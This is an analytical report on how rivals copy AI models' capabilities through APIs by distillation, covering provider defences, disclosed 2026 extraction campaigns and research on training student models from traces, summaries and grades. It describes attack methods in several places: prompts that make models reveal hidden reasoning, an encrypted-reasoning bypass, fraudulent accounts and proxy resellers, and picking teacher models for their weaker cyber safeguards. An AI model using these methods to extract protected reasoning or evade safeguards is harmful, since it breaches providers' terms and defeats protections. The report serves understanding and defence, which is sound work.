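# Defending AI model APIs against capability extraction: hidden reasoning, classifiers, account bans and their limits

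## How a model's capabilities can be copied through its API

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their most capable AI models over the internet. Customers receive only the text a model produces, but they can use that text to train another model, which may then be able to do much of what the first one does. These providers try to stop rivals from doing this without permission. They hide part of what their models write, alter some of the text they release, search their traffic for signs of copying and close accounts. In February 2026 all three companies disclosed copying campaigns against their services. On 8 September the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory about what they called industrial-scale campaigns by companies based in China, as Intelligence Community News reported in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

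Copying happens through the API, or application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends a prompt under an account key, and the provider runs the model on its own machines, returns the text, and charges for the amount processed. A script can send many thousands of prompts a day, while a person typing into a chat window might send a few dozen.

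### Teachers and students

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). With today's language models, she explains, the word usually refers to a simpler process of prompting one model to generate training data for another.

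To copy a model's capabilities, a developer first chooses prompts, which largely determine what the new model, the student, will learn. For a student that repairs faulty code, for example, the developer collects broken programs. The developer then sends the prompts to the original model, the teacher, and stores each one with its response, usually removing duplicates and obvious errors. Finally, the developer trains the student on the stored pairs.

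How much the student can learn from each pair depends on how much of the teacher the developer can see. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 0.95 and Sydney 0.03. A company distilling its own model can see these probabilities and train the student to match them by minimizing −Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x), where x is the prompt, y runs over the possible continuations, and p and q are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to each. The sum is smallest when q equals p.

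An outsider using an API generally sees only the text that the teacher produced. The outsider can still train the student to make that text more probable by lowering −log q(y|x) for each text collected. Averaged over many samples from the teacher, this comes to the same quantity as before. A handful of responses gives only a crude picture of the teacher's behaviour, which is one reason copying through an API takes a very large number of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, names the number of outputs obtained and the computing power available for training as two things that determine how capable the student becomes.

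### Reasoning traces, imitation and reward

Many of the most valuable outputs come from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving an answer. Asked what twelve pens cost at three for £2, a reasoning model may first write that twelve pens make four groups of three, and that four times £2 is £8. A student model trained on the trace gets the steps that lead to £8 as well as the answer itself.

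A developer can train a student on such material in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the student a problem and a good solution, then adjusts the student to make it more likely to write that solution. For the pens problem, the training example would be the question followed by the teacher's working and answer.

In reinforcement learning, the student attempts the pens problem ten times with no solution to imitate. A checking program gives one point to each attempt that ends in £8 and nothing to the rest, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) credits DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, with popularising this method of teaching models to reason. The paper also treats training students on the edited traces of much larger models as an established alternative.

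A simple program can check a numerical answer such as £8, but it cannot easily check whether someone has moved a large body of software into another programming language without breaking any of its features. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives this example. Grading such work requires a capable model, so a teacher model can help by marking the student's attempts, even if it writes no solutions for the student to copy. CNAS lists grading as one of four ways extractors use American models. The others are generating new training data, supplying chains of thought and cleaning up data that the extractor already has.

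The Frontier Model Forum describes another variant in which the teacher gives no explicit grade. The extractor sends the same prompts to the teacher and the student, trains a third model to tell their responses apart, and then trains the student until the third model can no longer distinguish them.

### Where extraction begins and ends

Capability extraction means collecting a model's outputs at scale to train another model to do what the first one does. An extractor is anyone who does this without permission. People often call it theft of the model, a term that covers several things that need different defences.

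Stealing a model means stealing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading system fill a file of several terabytes. Whoever copies the file has the whole model and can run or modify it without paying for the research, staff or training. Toner stresses that distillation cannot provide this. It supplies material for some stages of training a different model, and the extractor still needs a base model and the computers to train it. Measures that protect weights, such as network security and checks on insiders, do little against distillation, because the extractor can use the API as a paying customer instead of breaking in.

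Extracting private training data differs from copying a capability because it targets something the model memorised during training, such as a person's telephone number or a passage from a confidential document. A single verbatim passage may be a serious breach, whereas an extractor copying mathematical ability needs a great many answers because each is almost useless on its own. Toner sees a possible overlap, because if distillation let a company recreate a competitor's training data, the law could perhaps regard that as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

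Authorised distillation is the hardest use to distinguish from extraction because the two are technically the same activity. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper, faster Flash versions. Academics distil commercial models in their research, and Toner reports that the field largely accepts this if they are not building commercial competitors. According to CNAS, OpenAI has offered business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions.

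An ordinary customer can choose prompts, collect outputs and train on them, just as an extractor would. For example, an insurance company might pay for a frontier model to sort claims letters. After a year, it would have 50,000 letters labelled by the model, which it could use to fine-tune a small model and run that in-house to save money.

Has it done anything wrong? That depends first on its contract. If the provider sold it a distillation service, or its terms allow this use, the insurer has permission. The Frontier Model Forum's definition of authorised distillation is of little help, since it covers distillation inside a company and distillation from openly licensed models, and a customer training on purchased outputs fits neither description comfortably. Toner's test looks at purpose and is kinder to the insurer, whose letter-sorter does not compete with anything the provider sells,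 unless one counts the business the provider loses when the insurer stops paying for labels. (Whether that counts is a question about the wording of the contract.)

Suppose the insurer also trains on outputs about coding and general writing, and offers the resulting model to the public as a cheap assistant. Its training method and the way it buys outputs are unchanged, but it is now building a competitor, which is why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged that the campaigns they disclosed breached their terms. Whether this kind of training is legitimate depends on permission and purpose, and a provider can't observe either directly in a stream of requests. The Frontier Model Forum says that every extraction method it describes also has benign uses, which makes detection a significant technical challenge.

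The terminology is unsettled. Providers and officials speak of "adversarial distillation" or "distillation attacks". CNAS reserves the first term for unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction, so a Californian start-up that trained a rival model on forbidden outputs would not count. The Frontier Model Forum's usage depends on covert access and, often, broken terms of use, wherever the perpetrator is based. "Unauthorised distillation" is the plainer name for any distillation that breaks the teacher model's terms of use.

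Breaking the terms of use is primarily a breach of contract. CNAS argues that the methods extractors use to gain access, such as fraudulent credentials, may also be crimes under American law, including wire fraud. Any such crime would lie in how someone obtained access, even if nobody trained a model afterwards.

### From o1 to the letter of February 2026

AI companies began guarding reasoning traces in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw trace. The traces had been hard to obtain; *RL backlog*, from the newsletter Interconnects, estimates that OpenAI spent about 18 months getting the initial data to train o1. The Frontier Model Forum now says that companies with reasoning models typically obscure the full chain of thought.

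The first big public dispute followed in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it said had been cheap to train. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made a similar accusation, according to Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025). In April 2025, the US House Select Committee on China concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1.

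Interconnects disagreed on one point, saying flatly that DeepSeek had not distilled o1. The two sides were partly discussing different claims. The claim that DeepSeek trained on o1's reasoning traces is much stronger than the claim that it trained on ChatGPT's ordinary answers, because OpenAI was deliberately withholding the traces, while anyone with access to ChatGPT could collect its answers.

The public evidence for even the weaker claim is less solid than the accusers' confidence suggests. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony for the America First Policy Institute, points out that V3, the base model for R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is some evidence, but V3 could have picked up the habit from the many web pages that contain pasted ChatGPT text, without anyone at DeepSeek querying OpenAI's API. Mahmood also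 says that independent reporting has corroborated the committee's finding. However, the two articles he cites, Nolan's about what Sacks said and a *Wall Street Journal* story about OpenAI's own inquiry, both relay the accusation and add little to it. An outsider would need OpenAI's account logs or DeepSeek's training data to settle the matter.

OpenAI raised the subject again on 12 February 2026 in a letter to the same committee, "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". It complained that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on what the leading American developers had built, a phrase that Seetharaman and Arámburo quoted for Reuters. OpenAI also listed its layers of defence. A provider sees the requests it receives and the responses it returns, but the training happens on someone else's computers, so all the layers restrict what an extractor can ask for and collect.

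Heuristics are hand-written rules that flag suspicious traffic, such as a limit on the number of nearly identical prompts from one account. Classifiers are trained models that score a request, a conversation or an account for signs of extraction, and they can detect patterns that no rule covers. In manual review, a person examines the doubtful cases and can ask the kind of question that the insurer's case raises.

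OpenAI also trains its models not to reveal their reasoning. Withholding the trace is not enough, because some prompts still trick models into disclosing it, as CNAS notes. Monitoring for ranking behaviour is meant to catch customers who have the model compare or score large numbers of answers, as a developer would to collect grades for reinforcement learning. Checking only for copied answers or leaked traces would miss these customers.

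The last layer of defence is banning accounts. OpenAI told the committee that it removes the accounts of users it finds trying to build competing models through distillation, according to Chinascope's summary of press coverage. CNAS, which doubts that any one company can stop extraction alone, reports that developers and cloud companies also screen customers' identities when they sign up.

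## What the disclosed extraction campaigns did

Three companies made disclosures in February 2026. OpenAI's letter to the House committee and Google's description of an attack on its Gemini models both came on 12 February, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies on 23 February. By October, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government had accused more companies and reported much larger numbers. Only a provider sees its own traffic, so outsiders can't reproduce the counts and must rely largely on what each accuser chose to publish.

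### The February disclosures

Google made the most modest claims. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks and included an instruction about which language Gemini should think in. Google's researchers inferred that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. They say that Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces, but they claim only that this "lowered the risk", not that no traces got out.

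Google attributed extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world, without naming any. Its account of extraction doesn't mention China. But *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* (Wildeford) counts Google among three companies that had published evidence of campaigns by Chinese AI companies, and *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) does much the same.

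OpenAI told the committee that accounts tied to DeepSeek employees had used "obfuscated methods" to undercut its defences, including third-party routers that pass requests along and hide their origin, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). DeepSeek employees had also "developed code to access U.S. AI models", according to the letter, which Just Security quotes. OpenAI thought extractors had moved from collecting reasoning traces to using pipelines with several stages. Wildeford summarises the aim as recreating the whole process of training a model.

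Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's response) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies got access through proxy resellers, which buy it under accounts they control and sell it on.

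MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, roughly four-fifths, and focused on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million, covering tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. In a later phase, it also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek made only a little over 150,000 requests, about 1% of the total, but they show most clearly what an extractor can get besides answers to copy. It had Claude grade work against a rubric, for use in reinforcement learning. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished responses. It also had Claude produce "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from banned topics.

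Anthropic claimed high confidence in all three attributions. It cited network addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It said the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. If accurate, this is strong evidence, because the metadata of a reseller's ordinary customers would not be expected to match the profiles of Moonshot's senior staff.

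Anthropic says the timing of MiniMax's traffic matched the company's public product roadmap. Outsiders can check the roadmap but not the traffic. Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it. Many honest customers also switch quickly to a better model, so the speed of the switch is better evidence that MiniMax was watching Anthropic's releases closely than that it was extracting capabilities.

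### Alibaba, and customers who thought they were using Kimi

Uren reports that in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, which it said ran from 22 April to 5 June. Anthropic gave a fuller account on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report that accuses seven Chinese companies. The report attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three companies together. This period overlaps with the one in the June accusation, so figures for the two periods should not be added together. At its peak, the campaign ran to nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

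Anthropic says Alibaba mainly targeted the reasoning of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Alibaba had Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer, then saved the result and turned it into examples for supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic states without qualification that Alibaba used these transcripts to distil Claude's capabilities into versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from Kimi's customers to Claude and presented Claude's responses as Kimi's. It did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise, pasted in live credentials from several companies and had no way of knowing that they were going to an American company.

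DeepSeek forwarded requests from selected customers who were using other companies' coding tools, including Anthropic's. Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, about eighty times the total it reported in February.

These totals are a better guide to how much access each company had than to how much its models learned, because many of the exchanges may not have become training examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek also used the answers to forwarded requests to serve their customers, and Anthropic does not say what share the companies kept. Zhipu, a Beijing company that trades abroad as Z.ai, used most of the roughly 3 million exchanges attributed to it over ten days to clean up reasoning traces it had already captured. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant while building the systems that train its models.

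It is also hard to tell which company sent which requests. Some of the accounts Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, because several companies buy from the same proxy resellers. In those cases, a network address or payment card identifies only the reseller, so Anthropic must have used something else, probably the content of the requests, to attribute them. It claims high confidence in its attributions but doesn't explain how it made them.

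The September report also describes three smaller cases. In one, Xiaomi replayed its own customers' conversations and coding sessions to Claude more than 400,000 times to make data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In another, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged people's ordinary use of Claude. SenseTime therefore did not need to send the original requests itself.

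Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. As part of its evidence that MiniMax did this to harvest exchanges, Anthropic cites the fact that the service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none of MiniMax's. This is weak evidence, because a reseller in China has little reason to stock Chinese models that people there can buy directly. The concealed ownership is stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not name the shell company, so nobody else can look up who owns it.

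### The US government's advisory

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The joint advisory of 8 September, AA26-251A, named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the companies had together obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, through millions of requests going back to at least late 2024. The companies got access by misusing accounts and using proxy services. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese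 AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted.

How much this adds to the providers' accusations depends on where the agencies got their information. If they worked mainly from logs that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had handed over, the advisory rests on the same evidence as those accusations. The list of companies suggests that the agencies had at least some information beyond what Anthropic published. They named StepFun, which Anthropic did not accuse in its report two days later, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic did accuse.

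The figures are also hard to reconcile. If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges alone would total 151 billion tokens. The agencies' "billions" is accurate but oddly low for that total, and "millions of requests" is an even odder description of 151 million exchanges. The agencies were either counting something narrower or being deliberately vague.

The agencies' boldest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, is that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. Account records can show that a company collected many outputs, but to know that those outputs were the core of its strategy, the agencies would also need to know what else went into its models and how well the models would have performed without the American data. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask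 how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions. The agencies were more guarded about the Chinese government, which they said was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

### OpenAI's campaign of July 2026

OpenAI's next disclosure, on 30 September, concerned a narrower target. OpenAI said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that operators had tried to extract "protected reasoning", the record a model makes for itself while working through a task. The activity started at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped all of it by 28 July.

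Customers' software holds an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning between requests. In one method, the operators moved that copy into a different conversation and had a model there write out the reasoning. Nobody broke OpenAI's encryption. OpenAI described the requests as attempts that were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the company gave no success rate and didn't identify the models under attack.

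OpenAI was less sure than Anthropic about who was responsible. It said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor, and attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot rather than to Moonshot itself. It did not say how many of the 15,000 users were in that cluster. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the connection to Moonshot.

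The spike averages about four requests per user. An extractor spreading its work across many accounts would produce a similar average, but so would unconnected people trying a trick that was circulating. OpenAI says it banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, which favours the first explanation for at least part of the traffic.

Independent researchers have confirmed one part of the story. In a paper dated 10 August, they showed that they could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by handing the encrypted copy to a weaker model from the same company. The weakness was therefore real. (They ran their tests in early July, so a little of the earliest traffic OpenAI noticed could conceivably have been theirs. The spikes three weeks later are much harder to explain that way.)

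Moonshot is also the company on which the accusers' accounts agree most closely. In its September report, Anthropic says that Moonshot used a very similar method to recover Claude's reasoning between May and July. The two providers were looking at different traffic, and the months they described overlap. Together their accounts are stronger evidence than either alone, but they aren't fully independent, because providers share information about suspected extractors and OpenAI published its attribution almost three weeks after Anthropic did.

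### Zhipu and the October accusations

Anthropic's complaint against Zhipu partly concerns what the copied capability could do. Anthropic says Zhipu's researchers built hacking exercises from public data on software flaws, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the solutions. The researchers had first tried Anthropic's more capable Fable model but gave up when its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says they chose the other two models "expressly because" they judged their safeguards weaker.

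On 12 October Anthropic returned to the case in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), a post mainly about its new defences. It said Zhipu had distilled cyber capabilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, the US government's centre for AI standards, CAISI, later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber tasks. Anthropic's researchers found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get round.

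The government's rating is evidence of GLM-5.3's capabilities, but it doesn't show how the model acquired them. Zhipu had its own exercises, and if a program could check the solutions, Zhipu could have trained a model on them by reinforcement learning without anyone else's answers.

Later in October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to train their latest models. Its sources said the two companies had turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had tightened its defences. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* stresses that the sources are anonymous, that none of the three companies had confirmed the story, and that nobody has published logs or training data to support it.

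The table lists the campaigns for which a provider gave a volume.

| Accused | Period | Volume | Main target | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Gemini's reasoning in other languages | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Anthropic |
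| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding, tool use | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April | Over 400,000 exchanges | Data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million exchanges | Reasoning traces, software engineering | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million exchanges | Reasoning traces | Anthropic |
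| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Reasoning traces, grading | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Reasoning traces | Anthropic |
| People linked to Moonshot, perhaps others | 24–25 July | 16,000 requests | Hidden reasoning | OpenAI |

### Denials, and the missing link to the models

The Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer), and China's Commerce Ministry rejected the joint advisory the day after it appeared (eSecurity Planet). In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Tom's Hardware). Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the October claims (*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*,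 Reuters via The Straits Times).

Moonshot's denial is narrow, since a company could train a model on millions of Claude's answers at one late stage and still plausibly say that it had not created the model by distillation. Other replies defend the practice. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American companies are treating a widely accepted industry technique as theft and a threat to national security. The technique's wide acceptance doesn't answer the providers' complaint, which is about distillation without permission and through fake accounts.

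The accusers have published very little that anyone could check. In its September report, Anthropic gives counts, dates and sample instructions for the distillation campaigns, but no network addresses or account records. The same report includes more identifying detail about a network of fraudulent dating apps, listing the operators' domains, a network address and the names of the apps.

Anthropic may well know more than this, because some of the accused were using Claude to build their training systems. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor the training runs. Anthropic also claims to know why Zhipu's employees changed models, which suggests that it had read what they typed. If it has similar records for Alibaba, those records could link particular transcripts to a particular version of Qwen, which would be far better evidence than any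 count of exchanges.

Evidence from China supports the general accusation more than the accusations against specific companies. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that Chinese researchers write openly about imitating Western models by targeting their chains of thought. Their papers concern military research, so they make it more plausible that Chinese developers do this, but they don't show that Alibaba or Zhipu did. IBTimes UK points out that similar answers from two models would not prove it either. No outsider has yet published evidence that outputs from any of these campaigns were used to train Qwen 3.7, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

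## What a student model gains from traces, answers and grades

Outsiders can't measure how Alibaba's transcripts affected Qwen, but researchers can train a small model on known data and test it before and after. Many have done so since DeepSeek released R1. The results depend heavily on the kind of output the student learns from, and an extractor can collect six kinds.

| Output | Training step it feeds | Why an extractor wants it |
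|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning traces | Supervised fine-tuning | They contain the working as well as the result |
| Reasoning summaries | Supervised fine-tuning, usually after another model has expanded them | They list the main steps, and providers hand them out |
| Final answers | Supervised fine-tuning | Every customer gets them, often with a short worked solution |
| Agent transcripts with tool calls | Supervised fine-tuning | They record what the teacher did at each stage of a long task |
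| Grades and rankings | Reinforcement learning | They reward work that no program can check |
| New training tasks | Reinforcement learning | The student needs a large supply of problems at the right difficulty |

### Full reasoning traces

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment on its own models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company generated 800,000 samples with R1 and fine-tuned several smaller open models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. One of these students, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest. R1 itself solved 79.8%.

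DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, for over 10,000 steps, and it reached only 47.0% on AIME. The distilled model also scored higher on PhD-level science questions (62.1% to 55.0%) and programming (57.2% to 40.2%). A better recipe for reinforcement learning closes little of the gap, as *DAPO* (2025) reports 50% on AIME from the same base model in half as many steps.

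*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. With the same maths questions for both methods, reinforcement learning beat distillation for almost every model trained. The difference is probably due to the teacher. DeepSeek's students copied a model far stronger than reinforcement learning had made them. The main teacher in the later experiments was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen that had itself gone through the same modest reinforcement learning, so students had less to learn from it. An extractor querying a frontier model is in a situation closer to DeepSeek's.

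An extractor can also combine the two methods. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. If all ten attempts at the pens problem fail, the student learns nothing from reinforcement learning. Distillation increased the share of problems that a student solved at least once in many attempts, so reinforcement learning had more correct attempts to reward.

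A student model can learn from surprisingly little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces from an experimental Gemini model, whose API returned its reasoning at the time. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Qwen solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers made it keep reasoning each time it would have stopped, compared with 18 for Gemini.

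The figure of 1,000 is a little misleading, though, because the team collected traces for about 59,000 questions and then selected for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on a random 1,000 gave much worse results, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the selected set. Anyone watching Google's traffic would have seen all 59,000 questions. A careful extractor could do some of the filtering before sending any questions, because one of the team's filters dropped those that ordinary Qwen models could already answer.

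### Summaries and final answers

An extractor who can't get the traces has only summaries and answers to train on. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how much less a student gains without the real traces. The teacher was R1, whose traces are public and could be used for comparison. The researchers trained two students, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama from Meta, on R1's outputs for 10,000 questions. To reconstruct the traces, they had another model write plausible reasoning that fit R1's summaries and answers.

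The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved on MATH500 (competition maths), JEEBench (physics, chemistry and maths) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

| Training data | MATH500, Qwen / Llama | JEEBench, Qwen / Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 / 42.1 | 28.3 / 16.6 | 28.9 / 13.1 |
| Answers | 61.0 / 44.0 | 21.6 / 17.2 | 25.4 / 9.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 / 45.8 | 24.0 / 18.2 | 25.6 / 11.7 |
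| Reconstructed traces and answers | 71.8 / 50.2 | 36.3 / 24.2 | 30.9 / 8.8 |
| Full traces and answers | 72.2 / 59.6 | 43.7 / 23.8 | 33.2 / 9.8 |

Training on answers alone made Qwen worse on all three tests. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had already optimised it for MATH500, in which case further training could easily make it worse. Training on full traces raised its JEEBench score by 15 points, and training on reconstructed traces raised it by eight.

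The researchers also tried a commercial teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen scored 28.3% on JEEBench before training and 31.6% after training on the reconstructed traces, a gain of about three points. The headline comparison makes the gain look larger because it uses a baseline of 19.7%, the score of a Qwen trained on traces from the small model that the researchers had used to develop the reconstruction.

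When the researchers used R1 to develop the reconstruction instead, Qwen reached 43.7%, exactly what it gets from R1's own traces, which cost nothing to obtain. The results on MATH500 are better for their case. There the reconstructed traces beat R1's own by 76.0% to 72.2%, and collecting 15,000 responses instead of 10,000 raised the score to about 81%. (Ten thousand responses from GPT-5.4 mini cost them $173.)

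All these students were only fine-tuned. Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning, and the disadvantage of summaries nearly disappeared. They first used an open teacher so that they could compare its summaries with its full traces. A 3-billion-parameter Llama did worse after learning from expanded summaries than from the full traces, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the harder maths tests.

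The researchers repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose full traces they had recovered through the encrypted-reasoning weakness. The two students again performed about equally well. For Gemini Flash 3.6, the researchers had only the summaries because Google had already fixed the weakness.

This is a serious result for any provider that relies on summaries. Outsiders can check much of it because the researchers have published all their code except the part that extracts hidden traces. But it covers only maths, and no student that went through both stages had more than 3 billion parameters. A summary might leave out more of what matters in a long programming task than in a maths problem with a known answer.

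Other researchers are trying to reconstruct reasoning without summaries. *RECAST* (2026) uses only the final answer, and *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a single reconstruction model that also works on model families it wasn't trained on. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen scored 36.3% on JEEBench with the small model's help. When they removed the summary, that score fell to 29.7%, barely above where Qwen had started.

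### Transcripts of agents at work

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Its transcript records each action and its result. When an agent repairs a piece of software, it may end by reporting only that the tests now pass, which gives a student model almost nothing to imitate. The useful part of the transcript is the order in which the agent searched the files, tried a change, saw it fail and tried another.

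Hiding the reasoning leaves most of that record exposed. The customer's software usually runs the tool calls, so the provider must send them in readable form.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that removing the reasoning from training transcripts lowered a student model's success rate on WebArena, a test of completing tasks on websites, from 41.5% to 33.6%. The student trained only on the actions still reached about four-fifths of the full score, though some of that success may reflect what it could do before training.

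The student did worse when the researchers truncated each passage of reasoning than when they removed it. It scored 31.0% when they kept the first 500 characters and 26.8% when they kept 250, perhaps because it learned to stop mid-thought. Letting the teacher think for longer also lowered the student's score, to 24.4%. The researchers suspect that the teacher then did more of its reasoning in hidden text and wrote only a summary in the visible transcript.

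### The teacher as grader

With grades, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only marks them. Suppose an extractor wants a student that explains medicines to patients. In one prompt, the extractor asks why somebody on warfarin, a blood thinner, should avoid ibuprofen. No simple program can tell a good explanation from a bad one, so the extractor writes a rubric. An answer earns 4 points for explaining that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, 3 for suggesting a safer painkiller, 2 for listing warning signs and 1 for plain language. The student writes four answers, and the extractor sends them to the teacher with the rubric.

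The extractor then converts the teacher's scores into rewards. DeepSeek's formula for R1 is (r − mean) / std, where r is the score of one answer and std is the standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the scores of the whole group. Here the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.74.

| The student's answer | Teacher's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every item | 10 | +1.46 |
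| Explains the bleeding and suggests paracetamol, but in jargon and without warning signs | 7 | +0.37 |
| Explains the bleeding in jargon and stops there | 4 | −0.73 |
| Suggests paracetamol in jargon and never mentions bleeding | 3 | −1.10 |

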